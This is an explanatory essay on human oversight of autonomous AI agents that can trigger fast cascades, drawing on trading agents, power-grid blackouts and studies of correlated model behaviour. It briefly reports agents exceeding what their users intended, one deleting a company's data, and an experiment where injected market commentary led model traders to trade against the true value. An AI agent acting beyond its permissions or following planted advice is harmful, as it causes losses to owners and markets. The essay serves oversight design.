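# Human supervision of autonomous agents that can start fast cascades: when it is needed and when it is not

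## What a fast cascade is and what supervising an agent means

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. People now give such agents brokerage accounts and access to live computer systems. Supervising an agent means deciding what it may do alone, what must wait for a person, and how someone can stop it. Supervision is hardest when one wrong action can set off many others before anyone notices.

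Suppose the owner of a brokerage account tells an agent, before going to bed, to cut the account's exposure if the market turns volatile. At three in the morning a false news story moves a share price, and the agent treats the movement as volatility and sells. Few people trade at that hour, so the sale pushes the price down further, which triggers other people's automatic sell orders. The agent treats the new fall as more volatility and sells again. By breakfast the news agency has withdrawn its story, but the shares have already been sold, even though nothing malfunctioned. *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (The News International, 2026) uses a similar instruction as an example of what an agent has to interpret before it can act, and the American broker Robinhood (2026) has announced a feature, Loops, that will run a customer's strategy through the night.

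The chain of sales is a cascade because each step triggers further steps, and the total effect grows beyond that of the first action. A cascade is too fast for a person when the time available is shorter than the response time. The time available runs from the first wrong action until nobody can prevent serious harm. The response time is how long a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, plus how long the system takes to carry out the instruction. For the account owner that night, it includes several hours of sleep.

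Robinhood's new agents also illustrate the two basic forms of supervision. Under in-the-loop supervision, a person must approve an action before it happens. Under on-the-loop supervision, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Robinhood's agents ask for approval of each trade by default, but the customer can move from the first form to the second at any time by switching approval off. Neither form works very well overnight. An agent that needs approval has to wait until morning, when it is too late for the strategy to work. If the customer has switched approval off, nobody is watching the agent, so it isn't really under on-the-loop supervision.

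Stopping an agent may not end the harm, even if its owner is watchful. When Robinhood (2026) first opened its platform to customers' own agents in May, it gave those customers a kill switch, a control that stops all of an agent's activity at once. One tap disconnects the agent, but the account still holds whatever the agent bought, and market prices keep changing. A supervisor would like to reach a safe state, a condition in which people can leave a system alone without further harm, such as a lift standing at a floor with its doors open. Not every system has one. For example, a hospital that switches off its records system to protect the data also prevents its doctors from using the records.

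### Capability, authority and autonomy

People discussing agents often confuse capability, authority and autonomy, which vary independently. Capability is what an agent is skilled enough to do, such as devising a trading strategy or finding a flaw in a program. Authority is everything it can do with the permissions and credentials it can access. Autonomy is how much of that it does without asking.

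Switching an agent to a stronger language model raises its capability without changing its authority or autonomy. Moving more money into its account raises its authority. Turning off trade approval raises its autonomy, though it can still reach only the same money as before. A remedy for one of the three may leave the others unchanged. If an owner requires approval for every trade, the agent has less autonomy but the same authority, so it can still use all the money in its account if the approval step fails or the owner approves trades without reading them. Robinhood's separate account for agents limits authority, so an agent cannot lose money outside that account even when no one is supervising it. This protects the owner better than it protects other people affected by a cascade.

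An agent's authority is what the surrounding systems allow it to do, which can be much more than the person who deployed it intended. Excess authority is the part that person did not intend to give. For example, OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people install on their own machines, can run with all the permissions of the user who started it, and few users could list those permissions.

### Wiener's argument

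The worry that machines might act too fast for their supervisors is older than language models. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described it in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) began by rejecting the common assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore interfere with it whenever they like.

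Wiener allowed that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but understanding takes time. Machines are much faster than people over a limited range of work, so people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism is useless in practice. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than they are. Wiener gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before the driver can react to what they sense. He concluded that human understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance.

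Machines that learn widen the gap. Wiener cited checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat their programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen. The designers and operators of such machines lose track of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, so they struggle to foresee harm in time to prevent it.

Wiener's next argument, which bears most directly on kill switches, is that people steer by feedback, so the power to change a machine's course is of little use without the information that shows when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand without feedback about the body's position. When a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also described a bottle factory set to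 maximum production, which can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is slow by a trader's standards, but it still runs faster than its owner can understand the results. Wiener held that the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

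Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", whoever starts it had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. That is hard to ensure with an instruction typed in plain English at bedtime. Wiener offered owners who cannot be sure little beyond an appeal to use the imagination, and most of the practical work on supervising agents tries to fill that gap.

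Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, took the opposite view in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie". He wrote that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it outputs only what people have put in, and that any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own or follow from them. Samuel may well be right about where intentions come from, but the argument about time still holds, because the bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked.

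### Where agents act in 2026

Among the publicly visible uses of agents, trading has moved furthest. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described a service meant for all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers, with no technical skill required. Robinhood more cautiously described it as coming soon to eligible customers in the United States. Over 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for their own agents under the May scheme. The brokers and crypto firms eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents, and Scalable Capital in Germany has opened its platform to the major AI assistants. Roberts wrote that agents were transacting on Robinhood's platform nearly 30 million times a day, but the company's figure counts uses of its tools, which include sources of market data. Many of those uses must be look-ups, and the number of trades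 is unknown.

Professional traders are slower to hand trades to agents, and those in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to stay in work for a while. So the people using agents to trade at the moment are largely private customers with small accounts. Many small accounts can still have a large combined effect. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

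In computer operations, agents edit files, run commands and change live systems, often with the credentials of the person who launched them. The OpenClaw agent and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects on record in early 2026. Agents can do damage quickly and visibly, as when one deleted data belonging to the software company PocketOS.

There seems to be much less public evidence of language-model agents running power grids or chemical plants by themselves. Plants have long used automatic controllers that hold a temperature or pressure without human approval, and learning software has gone somewhat further. In 2022, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa reported that a program trained by trial and error had controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days. That program had one narrow task. An agent that chose its own steps across a whole plant would be a larger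 change, and operators considering one have less experience to draw on than brokers do.

### Two positions and a middle one

Some people argue that consequential actions need a human decision because agents err in ways that testing does not reveal. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond what their users intended and that many-step reasoning is hard to audit afterwards. The News International reported that FINRA also expects models to fail in conditions outside their experience, such as geopolitical shocks. No test can cover an event that nobody has thought of, and wrong trades do the most damage during a shock. A person with the power to refuse an action only has to recognise an error when it appears on the screen, without having predicted it. According to St. Clair's article, professional traders expect people to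 keep the job partly because of the risk of rogue agents, although they have an obvious interest in that conclusion.

The other camp replies that nobody can approve every action at the speed and volume of agents, and that a rule requiring it gives false comfort. Robinhood's figures work out at nearly 200 tool uses a day for each agent account. Nobody would read that many requests carefully, and people who try soon develop approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests, most of them harmless. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reached a related conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. It found that effective oversight takes adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient sight of its actions, meaningful control over it and timely intervention, and that a user who lacks the first three cannot intervene effectively. These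 conditions are hardly easier to meet in markets than in a laboratory. Robinhood's risk disclosure of May makes customers responsible for monitoring their positions, and warns them that agents' strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. Bank of England officials have also suggested that relying on human oversight might no longer be realistic, according to Philippine Times' *AI agents could trigger market meltdown*. These problems do not justify leaving agents unsupervised. Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share the burden of oversight, which now falls on the individual user.

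Both camps accept that agents make mistakes, but they disagree about whether a person who must approve the agent's actions will catch those mistakes. That person is likely to catch a mistake in a weekly payment but likely to miss one in a stream of orders.

An international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to a consensus in July that falls between the two. More than 100 people from companies, universities and government bodies in 13 countries contributed to it. In its tenth principle for managing agents, on human oversight, they accepted that people cannot approve each action in a long chain. They called for human decisions at defined points, which depend on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They would supplement these decisions with on-the-loop monitoring, review of actions in batches, and other AI systems that help with the checking. They said developers should build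 agents that can pause and request a decision, and deployers should choose the mix of oversight that fits their own operation. The people in charge may relax the approvals only after an agent has shown itself reliable.

The contributors called their findings exploratory, and the three criteria leave out speed, which is a gap for fast cascades. The first sale in the overnight example was small, and the owner could have bought the shares back a minute later. Judged by itself, it might have gone through without a check. The danger was in what the sale set off and how soon, which nobody can tell from the action alone.

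### The questions to answer, in order

Anyone deciding how to supervise an agent therefore needs to examine the system around it before considering an approval button, because the answer to an early question can settle a later one. For example, if no person could act in time, there is little point in hiring someone to watch.

1. How fast and how far could an error spread, including through other agents that react to the same signal?
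2. Could a person notice, understand and stop it within the time available?
3. Would human review prevent more harm than its delays and costs create?
4. Which actions should wait at an approval gate, where the agent stops until a person says yes or no?
5. What automatic limits, enforced by a machine outside the agent, should cover the actions that are too fast for people?
6. What can the agent do that nobody meant to let it do, and who will remove that authority?
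7. What record of good performance would justify less review, and what would bring the review back?
8. Who answers for the harm when no person approved the action?

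## Estimating how fast and how far an error can spread

Before choosing any kind of oversight, a supervisor needs to estimate how long a small loss takes to become intolerable, which gives the time available to respond. The supervisor also needs to estimate how many further events each event triggers, which shows whether the trouble will die out without help. Both calculations are simple, but trustworthy data for them is much harder to find, as two large blackouts show.

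### The time available

Suppose a loss begins at L0 and grows at a constant rate g, like a debt at compound interest. After a time t it has reached L0 × e^(gt). If H is the smallest loss the owner cannot tolerate, the time available, T, is the time the loss takes to reach H:

T = ln(H/L0) / g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Say that a trading agent's first wrong order loses $1,000, and that its owner cannot survive a loss of $1 million. Each sale lowers the price of the next, so the loss doubles every five seconds, which makes g about 0.139 per second. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, and dividing it by 0.139 gives about 50 seconds. (Knight Capital, a trading firm that faulty software nearly bankrupted in 2012, had the better part of an hour.)

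In a slower case, an agent might write wrong prices into 20 records of a company's catalogue. Other programs copy the prices into quotes and invoices, and the number of wrong records grows at a rate of 0.7 per hour, roughly doubling each hour. If the staff can repair up to 5,000 records before customers suffer, T is ln(250)/0.7, or just under eight hours. Someone who checks the catalogue twice a day would probably catch an error that began in the morning, but one that began at closing time would spread past 5,000 records before anyone saw it.

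Because of the logarithm, a bigger reserve adds little time. If the trading agent's owner could bear a loss of $10 million instead of $1 million, T would rise only from 50 seconds to 66. Halving the growth rate would double T to 100 seconds. For the same reason, late detection leaves little time to respond. If an alarm sounds when the loss reaches $100,000, an owner who can bear a loss of $1 million has 17 seconds left.

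The weakest assumption in this estimate is that losses compound at a constant rate. Some losses don't compound. An agent that sends wrong payments at a steady pace loses the same amount every minute, so its owner can calculate T by dividing the tolerable loss by that amount. For other losses, the growth rate rises as they spread, so using a rate measured early makes T far too long. It is safer to base g on the fastest reaction the surrounding systems are capable of, even if nobody has seen them react that fast.

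### The branching number

The branching number, R, is the average number of further events each event triggers. Epidemiologists use the same idea for infections. One initial event leads on average to R events in the next round, R² in the round after, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total, counting the first event, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R). An R of 0.5 gives 2 events, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100.

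When R is 1 or above, the sum has no finite value, and the error can keep spreading until it has nothing left to affect or something stops it. In a power grid, for example, failures end if there are no lines left to fail. In the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes, a five-second pause in trading helped to halt the fall. A single chain can die out early by chance even when R is well above 1, so a few harmless incidents don't prove that a system is safe.

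If each round takes a time τ, the number of new events grows at a rate g = ln(R)/τ. An R of 2 with five seconds between rounds produces the doubling in the trading example. Slowing each round gives people more time, but the cascade dies out only if someone gets R below 1.

To estimate R for an agent, an engineer can list everything that reacts automatically to one of its actions and add up the chances that each will react badly. Suppose 12 programs read a settings file that the agent edits, and each has a 5 percent chance of responding to a bad edit with another bad change. R is then 0.6, and the expected total is 2.5 events. On a busy day, when the programs have less spare capacity, the chance might rise to 9 percent. R is then 1.08, and the expected total is no longer finite.

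Small errors in estimating R therefore matter much more when R is near 1. If an engineer estimates R at 0.5 and it is really 0.55, the average total is 2.2 events instead of 2. With the same error at an estimate of 0.9, the average is 20 instead of 10, and at 0.95 it has no limit. If events trigger one another independently, it takes about 1,500 of them to tell an R of 0.95 from an R of 1 with reasonable confidence, and few owners have records of that many.

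Power grids are an exception, because their operators log every line failure. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) used such records to measure R, and found that each outage led on average to 0.28 outages in the next round. Although that implies only about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one, 0.7 percent of the incidents grew to ten or more outages, and cascading made an incident of more than five outages about ten times as likely. An owner needs to know R for bad days, but this average includes calm days too.

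### Perrow's two properties

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, identified two properties of systems in which small failures combine into large ones. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called an accident "normal" if it follows from the way a system is built, even if it rarely happens.

Tight coupling is the easier of the two to recognise. *When accidents are normal* quotes the book as defining it to mean that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". A supervisor can look for it by asking what would happen if one step stopped for ten minutes. A late delivery would hardly affect a shop with a week's stock, so the shop is loosely coupled to its supplier. A power grid is tightly coupled because it has to match supply to demand continuously, and a shortfall affects everyone on it within seconds. Software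 becomes more tightly coupled when one program acts immediately on another's output. A queue that holds requests until someone releases them loosens the coupling.

Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another outside the normal sequence of work, whether or not anyone designed them to. It is common where one component serves several purposes, or where operators have to infer the state of the system from indirect readings. One test is to switch off a component in a copy of the system and compare what fails with what the engineers predicted. If something fails that they did not predict, their list of connections is incomplete, and any value of R they calculated from it omits the missing connections. Interactive complexity also makes estimates of the time available unreliable, in addition to tight coupling shortening that time.

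Perrow also argued that extra warnings and safeguards can make matters worse because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Adding a second agent to watch the first will probably create some of the same trouble.

The main objection is that nobody can measure either property very well in advance. Neither has an agreed unit, and an investigator who already knows that a system failed will easily find complexity in it. The properties also change. Better organisation and technology reduced both in air traffic control, so a rating can go out of date. These are good reasons not to rely on a system's Perrow score. The questions are still worth asking, because a surprising answer gives the supervisor reason to distrust a low R.

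### North America, 14 August 2003

The first blackout cut power to an area of about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. In the timeline below, "trip" means to disconnect automatically.

| Time | Event | Phase |
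|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generating unit trips, and the Cleveland area has to import more power | Slow |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls without anyone noticing | Slow |
| 14:54 | The backup for the alarm server fails | Slow |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and trips at 44 percent of its rated load | Slow |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and trips at 88 percent | Slow |
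| 15:41 | A third line does the same at 93 percent, as smaller lines begin to fail | Slow |
| 15:45 | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system | Slow |
| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis-Star line trips | Turning point |
| 16:08:59 | Line and generator failures accelerate | Fast |
| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid | Fast |
| 16:13 | The cascade is over, with more than 508 generating units shut down | Fast |

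Each line that failed shifted its power onto the others. When the second line failed, the load on the third rose from an estimated 82 percent of its normal rating to 120 percent. After the Sammis-Star line failed, relays (devices that disconnect a line to protect it) responded to heavy loads as if they were short circuits, and each disconnection overloaded more lines. R rose, and the time between rounds shrank from many minutes to seconds.

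The slow phase lasted an hour from the first line failure. The investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57. This was about an eighth of the company's load that afternoon, but nobody tried it. The investigators judged that no human intervention could have stopped the cascade after that time.

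FirstEnergy's operators didn't know the state of their own grid. They took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well, and they used out-of-date readings to dismiss telephone calls that contradicted them. A neighbouring utility rang at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line trip. At 15:42 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant, troubled by voltage swings, told them, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." The operators seldom shared such clues with one another, and the control room had no wall map that might have helped them put the clues together. The company's computer staff knew that the servers had failed but didn't tell the control room.

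The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. Its software for modelling the grid had given a bad result at 12:15. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to fix the problem, forgot to turn them back on, and went to lunch. Further data problems kept the software from working properly until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

Even with better information, FirstEnergy might not have cut enough load in time, because it could cut off few of its customers by remote control and would probably have spent some of the hour sending people out to switches. The load it needed to cut also grew quickly as more lines failed. An estimate that counts the time available from 15:05 to 16:05 is technically correct, but people who didn't know the hour had begun couldn't use much of it.

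### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Spain's operators were better informed but had far less time. The expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, called the April 2025 blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage. The timeline comes from the panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the 472-page report.

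| Time | Event | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | The first significant voltage variations appear | Slow |
| 12:03–12:08 | Power on the grid begins to oscillate, then settles | Slow |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second oscillation, of a kind that spans the continent, follows | Slow |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb as large wind and solar plants reduce output | Fast |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 megawatts | Fast |
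| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, cutting off 727 megawatts | Fast |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces trip, cutting off 928 megawatts | Fast |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid | Fast |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops, and the system collapses | Fast |

The mechanism involves reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing work. Equipment that absorbs it holds the voltage down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so the loss of about 500 megawatts of output also reduced absorption. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this alone shifted the balance by about 100 megavars, the unit of reactive power. The Granada plants had been absorbing another 165 megavars. Each disconnection raised the voltage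 at other plants, whose protective relays then disconnected them too.

Measuring the growth rate during this phase would have given a badly wrong answer. For 19 seconds after the Granada trip, no other large group of plants disconnected. Then 1,655 megawatts disconnected within about two seconds. Official thresholds were also too slow for the event. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) reproduces the panel's finding that Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent too high for 16 seconds, but Europe's rules for classifying incidents only count a voltage violation if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

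Operators made several decisions during the slow phase. According to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a generating unit in Andalusia had dropped out of the schedule the evening before. The Spanish operator replaced it overnight, then concluded in the morning that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. When the oscillations came, Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol, connecting more lines and reducing the flow between the two countries. The oscillations died down, but the same measures raised the voltage. This is an example of Perrow's interactive complexity, because the correct response to one danger used up the margin against another.

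These operators could see the oscillations and had a procedure for them, but their tools were too slow and they couldn't see how little margin remained. Spain's operators switched shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some while the voltage was low during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was in use. They had no time to connect the rest. The panel judged manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds, according to Albustami and Taha. Operators also couldn't see most rooftop solar systems, some of which were switching themselves off. Spain's rules let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, but some plants were allowed to disconnect at that same voltage. Automatic defences started, but they were designed for power shortages and couldn't stop an overvoltage.

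People still disagree about who should have acted. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, blames power plants that disconnected wrongly and others that broke the voltage-control rules. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025), the Spanish government found that the grid lacked enough voltage control, and Sara Aagesen, the deputy prime minister, said that earlier action could have avoided the point of no return. The panel's findings support part of each account. Some plants did disconnect too early, and the panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of voltage control could have prevented the cascade. On either account, the decisions that mattered came before 12:32, when the voltage was still within limits and nobody had an obvious reason to worry.

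Albustami and Taha tried to give operators the information they had been missing. Their program uses the current state of a grid to calculate which relays each possible next event would trip, which is close to measuring R before the cascade starts. In simulations, including one that reproduced the Iberian mechanism on a model grid of 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that caused a further trip within the relays' reaction time. However, it needs the actual relay settings, and in Spain many of those differed from what the rules required. The program marks plants with missing data as unknown instead of safe, and it is sensible to do the same when estimating R by hand.

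### Signs that an estimate is too optimistic

Hidden shared dependencies are probably the most common reason an estimate is too low. If two independent safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time, both will fail at once on about one occasion in 10,000. If they rely on the same computer, the figure may be closer to one in 100. FirstEnergy's control room had chart recorders that might have revealed the trouble, but many took their data from the servers that had failed. Their pens kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line, and apparently nobody noticed. An owner can look for such links by tracing every safeguard back to its power supply, network, login and data source.

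The formula for T also assumes that the loss starts small, which is not true of a change that goes everywhere at once. If an agent sends a faulty setting to one machine out of 1,000, its owner has some time before the fault spreads to the rest. If it sends the setting to all 1,000 together, L0 already equals H and T is zero, however low R is. Separate owners can produce the same effect unintentionally. In Spain, changes in market schedules could lead many plants to alter their output in the same minute, and trading agents that react alike to one piece of news could have a similar effect. L0 should therefore be the loss from the largest change that can happen in a single step.

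The value of H often depends on a backup. An owner may consider the loss of a database tolerable because restoring it would take an afternoon, but if the backup is in the same account and the agent's credentials can delete both, the first wrong command may cause a permanent loss. The owner should check that someone has restored the data from a copy the agent cannot reach. A backup can also fail from the same fault as the main system. When FirstEnergy's main alarm server failed at 14:41, its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

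## When many agents act on the same signal

Owners who each supervise their agent carefully can still set off a cascade together, because each sees only their own agent's actions. Suppose 10,000 people have told their agents to cut exposure if the market turns volatile. A news agency publishes a false story, and each agent asks its owner for approval to sell 300 shares. The story comes from a reputable source, the sale follows the instruction, and the order is small, so each owner, who can't see the other 9,999 requests, reads the request and reasonably approves it. Together they sell three million shares, possibly into a market without enough buyers.

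A true story can also start a cascade. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) warns that agents acting as intended could speed up movements of deposits if they respond alike to the same information. One saver acts sensibly by leaving a bank that may be in trouble, but a sound bank can fail if all its savers leave within an hour. Similarly, many of the Spanish power plants that disconnected in April 2025 did so to protect their own equipment.

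### How correlation removes the safety of numbers

Having many traders usually protects a market from individual mistakes, because one buys too much while another buys too little. Suppose each agent's order is typically $1,000 too large or too small. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the average error of 100 agents is typically $100.

Correlation, written ρ, measures how far the errors move together. It is 0 if one agent's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if all the agents err identically. If σ is the typical error of one agent and N is the number of agents, then:

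variance of the average error = σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The typical average error is the square root of this variance. As N grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same.

| Correlation | Typical average error, 100 agents | Typical average error, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $10 |
| 0.01 | $141 | $100 |
| 0.1 | $330 | $316 |
| 0.5 | $711 | $707 |

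With a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between agents' errors, going from 100 agents to 10,000 barely reduces the average error. The group is never more reliable than ten independent agents, because correlation limits the effective number of independent agents to 1/ρ. The combined error of 10,000 agents is about $3.2 million, compared with $100,000 if they were independent. Because their orders arrive together, they all count towards the starting loss, L0.

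### How alike language models are

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation for language models making trading decisions. They first separated each decision into a corrective part and a non-corrective part. The corrective part is the response to a gap between a share's price and its true value. If a share trades at $100 and the available information puts its true value at $120, the $20 gap is a reason to buy, and buying moves the price towards $120. The non-corrective part is everything the gap doesn't explain, such as a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. It can be sensible, but it can also push the price away from the true value if many agents share it.

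Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. The researchers ran every scenario five times per model and averaged the answers. They then fitted a straight line to predict each model's trades from the gap, and subtracted the predicted trades from the actual ones. For each of the 21 pairs of models, they calculated how closely these remainders matched across scenarios.

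Pairs of more capable models were more alike. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Neither tests trading. The MMLU-Pro score, together with whether two models shared a provider, accounted for 58 percent of the variation between pairs. Using the Arena score instead accounted for slightly less than half. Adding models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. By the formula above, ρ is therefore nearly 0.5, so even a very large group would be only about as steady as two independent models.

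The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each model appears in six of them and one unusual model could affect the whole result. Ross and colleagues also found that sharing a provider made no significant difference, and inferred that using models from more companies would not remove the main cause of correlation. But the paper lists only eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and any seven of them include just three pairs from the same company, which is too few to rule out an effect. A firm that uses two providers can't be sure of getting two independent opinions, but the second provider may still help.

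Nobody has established why capable models behave alike. Ross and colleagues suggested that models trained on overlapping data learn to detect the same features, or that training towards answers people prefer makes their responses more uniform. Either explanation would also make one model a less reliable check on another. Ross and colleagues cite Kim and others, who compared more than 350 models and found roughly 60 percent agreement on incorrect answers, and Goel and others, who found that such agreement increases with capability. An AI reviewer may therefore approve a bad trade for the same reason that the agent proposed it.

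### Accurate and misleading information

Agreement between agents helps a market when they are right. Ross and colleagues showed this in a simulated market for a single asset, which ran for 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through, and later fell to 90. Some traders used a language model, and the rest traded at random. The model-driven traders saw the price, its recent history, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the true value. After each round, the price moved in proportion to net buying or selling.

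As model-driven traders replaced random ones, the price followed the true value more closely with all three models tested. With only model-driven traders, the typical gap between price and value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet has the highest general scores of the three but left the largest gap, because it traded most cautiously on any given difference between price and value. Ross and colleagues called the outcome mixed because average accuracy improved but peak instability grew.

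They then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the comments were generic and contradictory, every order the agents placed still pushed the price towards the true value. In another version, all eight comments said the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high and advised trading on a lower figure. An agent that follows this advice lowers an estimate of 120 to 96 or less, so at a price of 100 it sells when it should buy.

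When all the traders were model-driven, the misleading comments made the average gap between price and value five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of orders in the right direction fell to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet, which was below the 50 percent expected by chance. Each additional agent improved the market when the information was accurate and made it worse when the information was misleading.

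This was a severe test. The comments told the agents how to trade, which makes them closer to an attack on the agents than to ordinary bad news, and nobody corrected them. The market also had no informed traders who could profit by buying the underpriced asset. Such traders might have pushed the price back up, although in a real panic they might have lacked the money or nerve. Every model-driven trader in a given run used the same model, so the simulation doesn't show what a mixture of companies' models would do. It shows a way agents could destabilise a market, but not how often that would happen or how much damage it would do.

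### Agents that don't copy one another

There is also evidence that language models could make markets calmer. Traders herd when they ignore their private information to follow the crowd, which can inflate a bubble or spread a panic. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), both economists in the Federal Reserve System, repeated a herding experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the professionals with four language models.

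In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. In the simpler version, following the private signal is always the best choice. The models did so in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. In the other version, the price adjusts slowly, so copying others can be profitable. The models followed their own signals 97 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the professionals. They never herded, although herding would have been profitable in just over a third of cases.

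The models' explanations suggest that this wasn't entirely good judgement. In nearly two thirds of them, the model valued the asset from its own signal alone and ignored what the earlier trades revealed. After a run of sales had cut the price to 15.52, one agent with a bad signal still bought. It valued a 30 percent chance of 100 at 30, without considering that the earlier sellers might have information about the asset.

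Hansen and Lee got the models to herd by telling them when herding was most profitable. In the version with slow price changes, the models then herded in 47 percent of decisions, and their average winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's play money. A firm that tunes its agents for profit would therefore have a reason to encourage herding, so the calm behaviour of untuned models is weak evidence of how the agents that firms eventually use will behave.

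In one variation of the experiment, agents also made the same mistake without copying each other. The original experiment used white for good signals and blue for bad ones. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold on good news and bought on bad in every decision. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. An unexpected format change in a data feed might likewise cause every copy of one model to make the same mistake at once, and testing a single copy beforehand could reveal the fault.

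The two sets of results are compatible because herding and correlation are different. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each trader has a separate signal. If eight traders each follow a separate signal with a 30 percent chance of being wrong, all eight will be misled only about once in 15,000 times. If they all follow the same signal, all eight will be misled 30 percent of the time, even if none of them looks at what the others do. Agents that depend on one news feed are in the second situation, so not copying one another doesn't protect them.

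Unlike Ross and colleagues, Hansen and Lee compared models with professionals on the same task. But they deliberately avoided modelling a realistic market, and left it to others to study the effects of many traders using similar models. Their traders also acted one at a time, so the experiment couldn't produce a sudden rush of orders.

### What central banks are finding out

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements launched *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. This more realistic test will put language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated financial market. The researchers will compare the agents with portfolio managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. Ross and colleagues compared language models only with random traders, so they couldn't tell whether the models are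 any more alike than the simple trading programs already in markets. Project Logos could answer that question, but it hasn't published results yet.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that trading agents might collude undetected or worsen volatility, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* In October 2025, he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. But he mentioned herding as a possible future risk.

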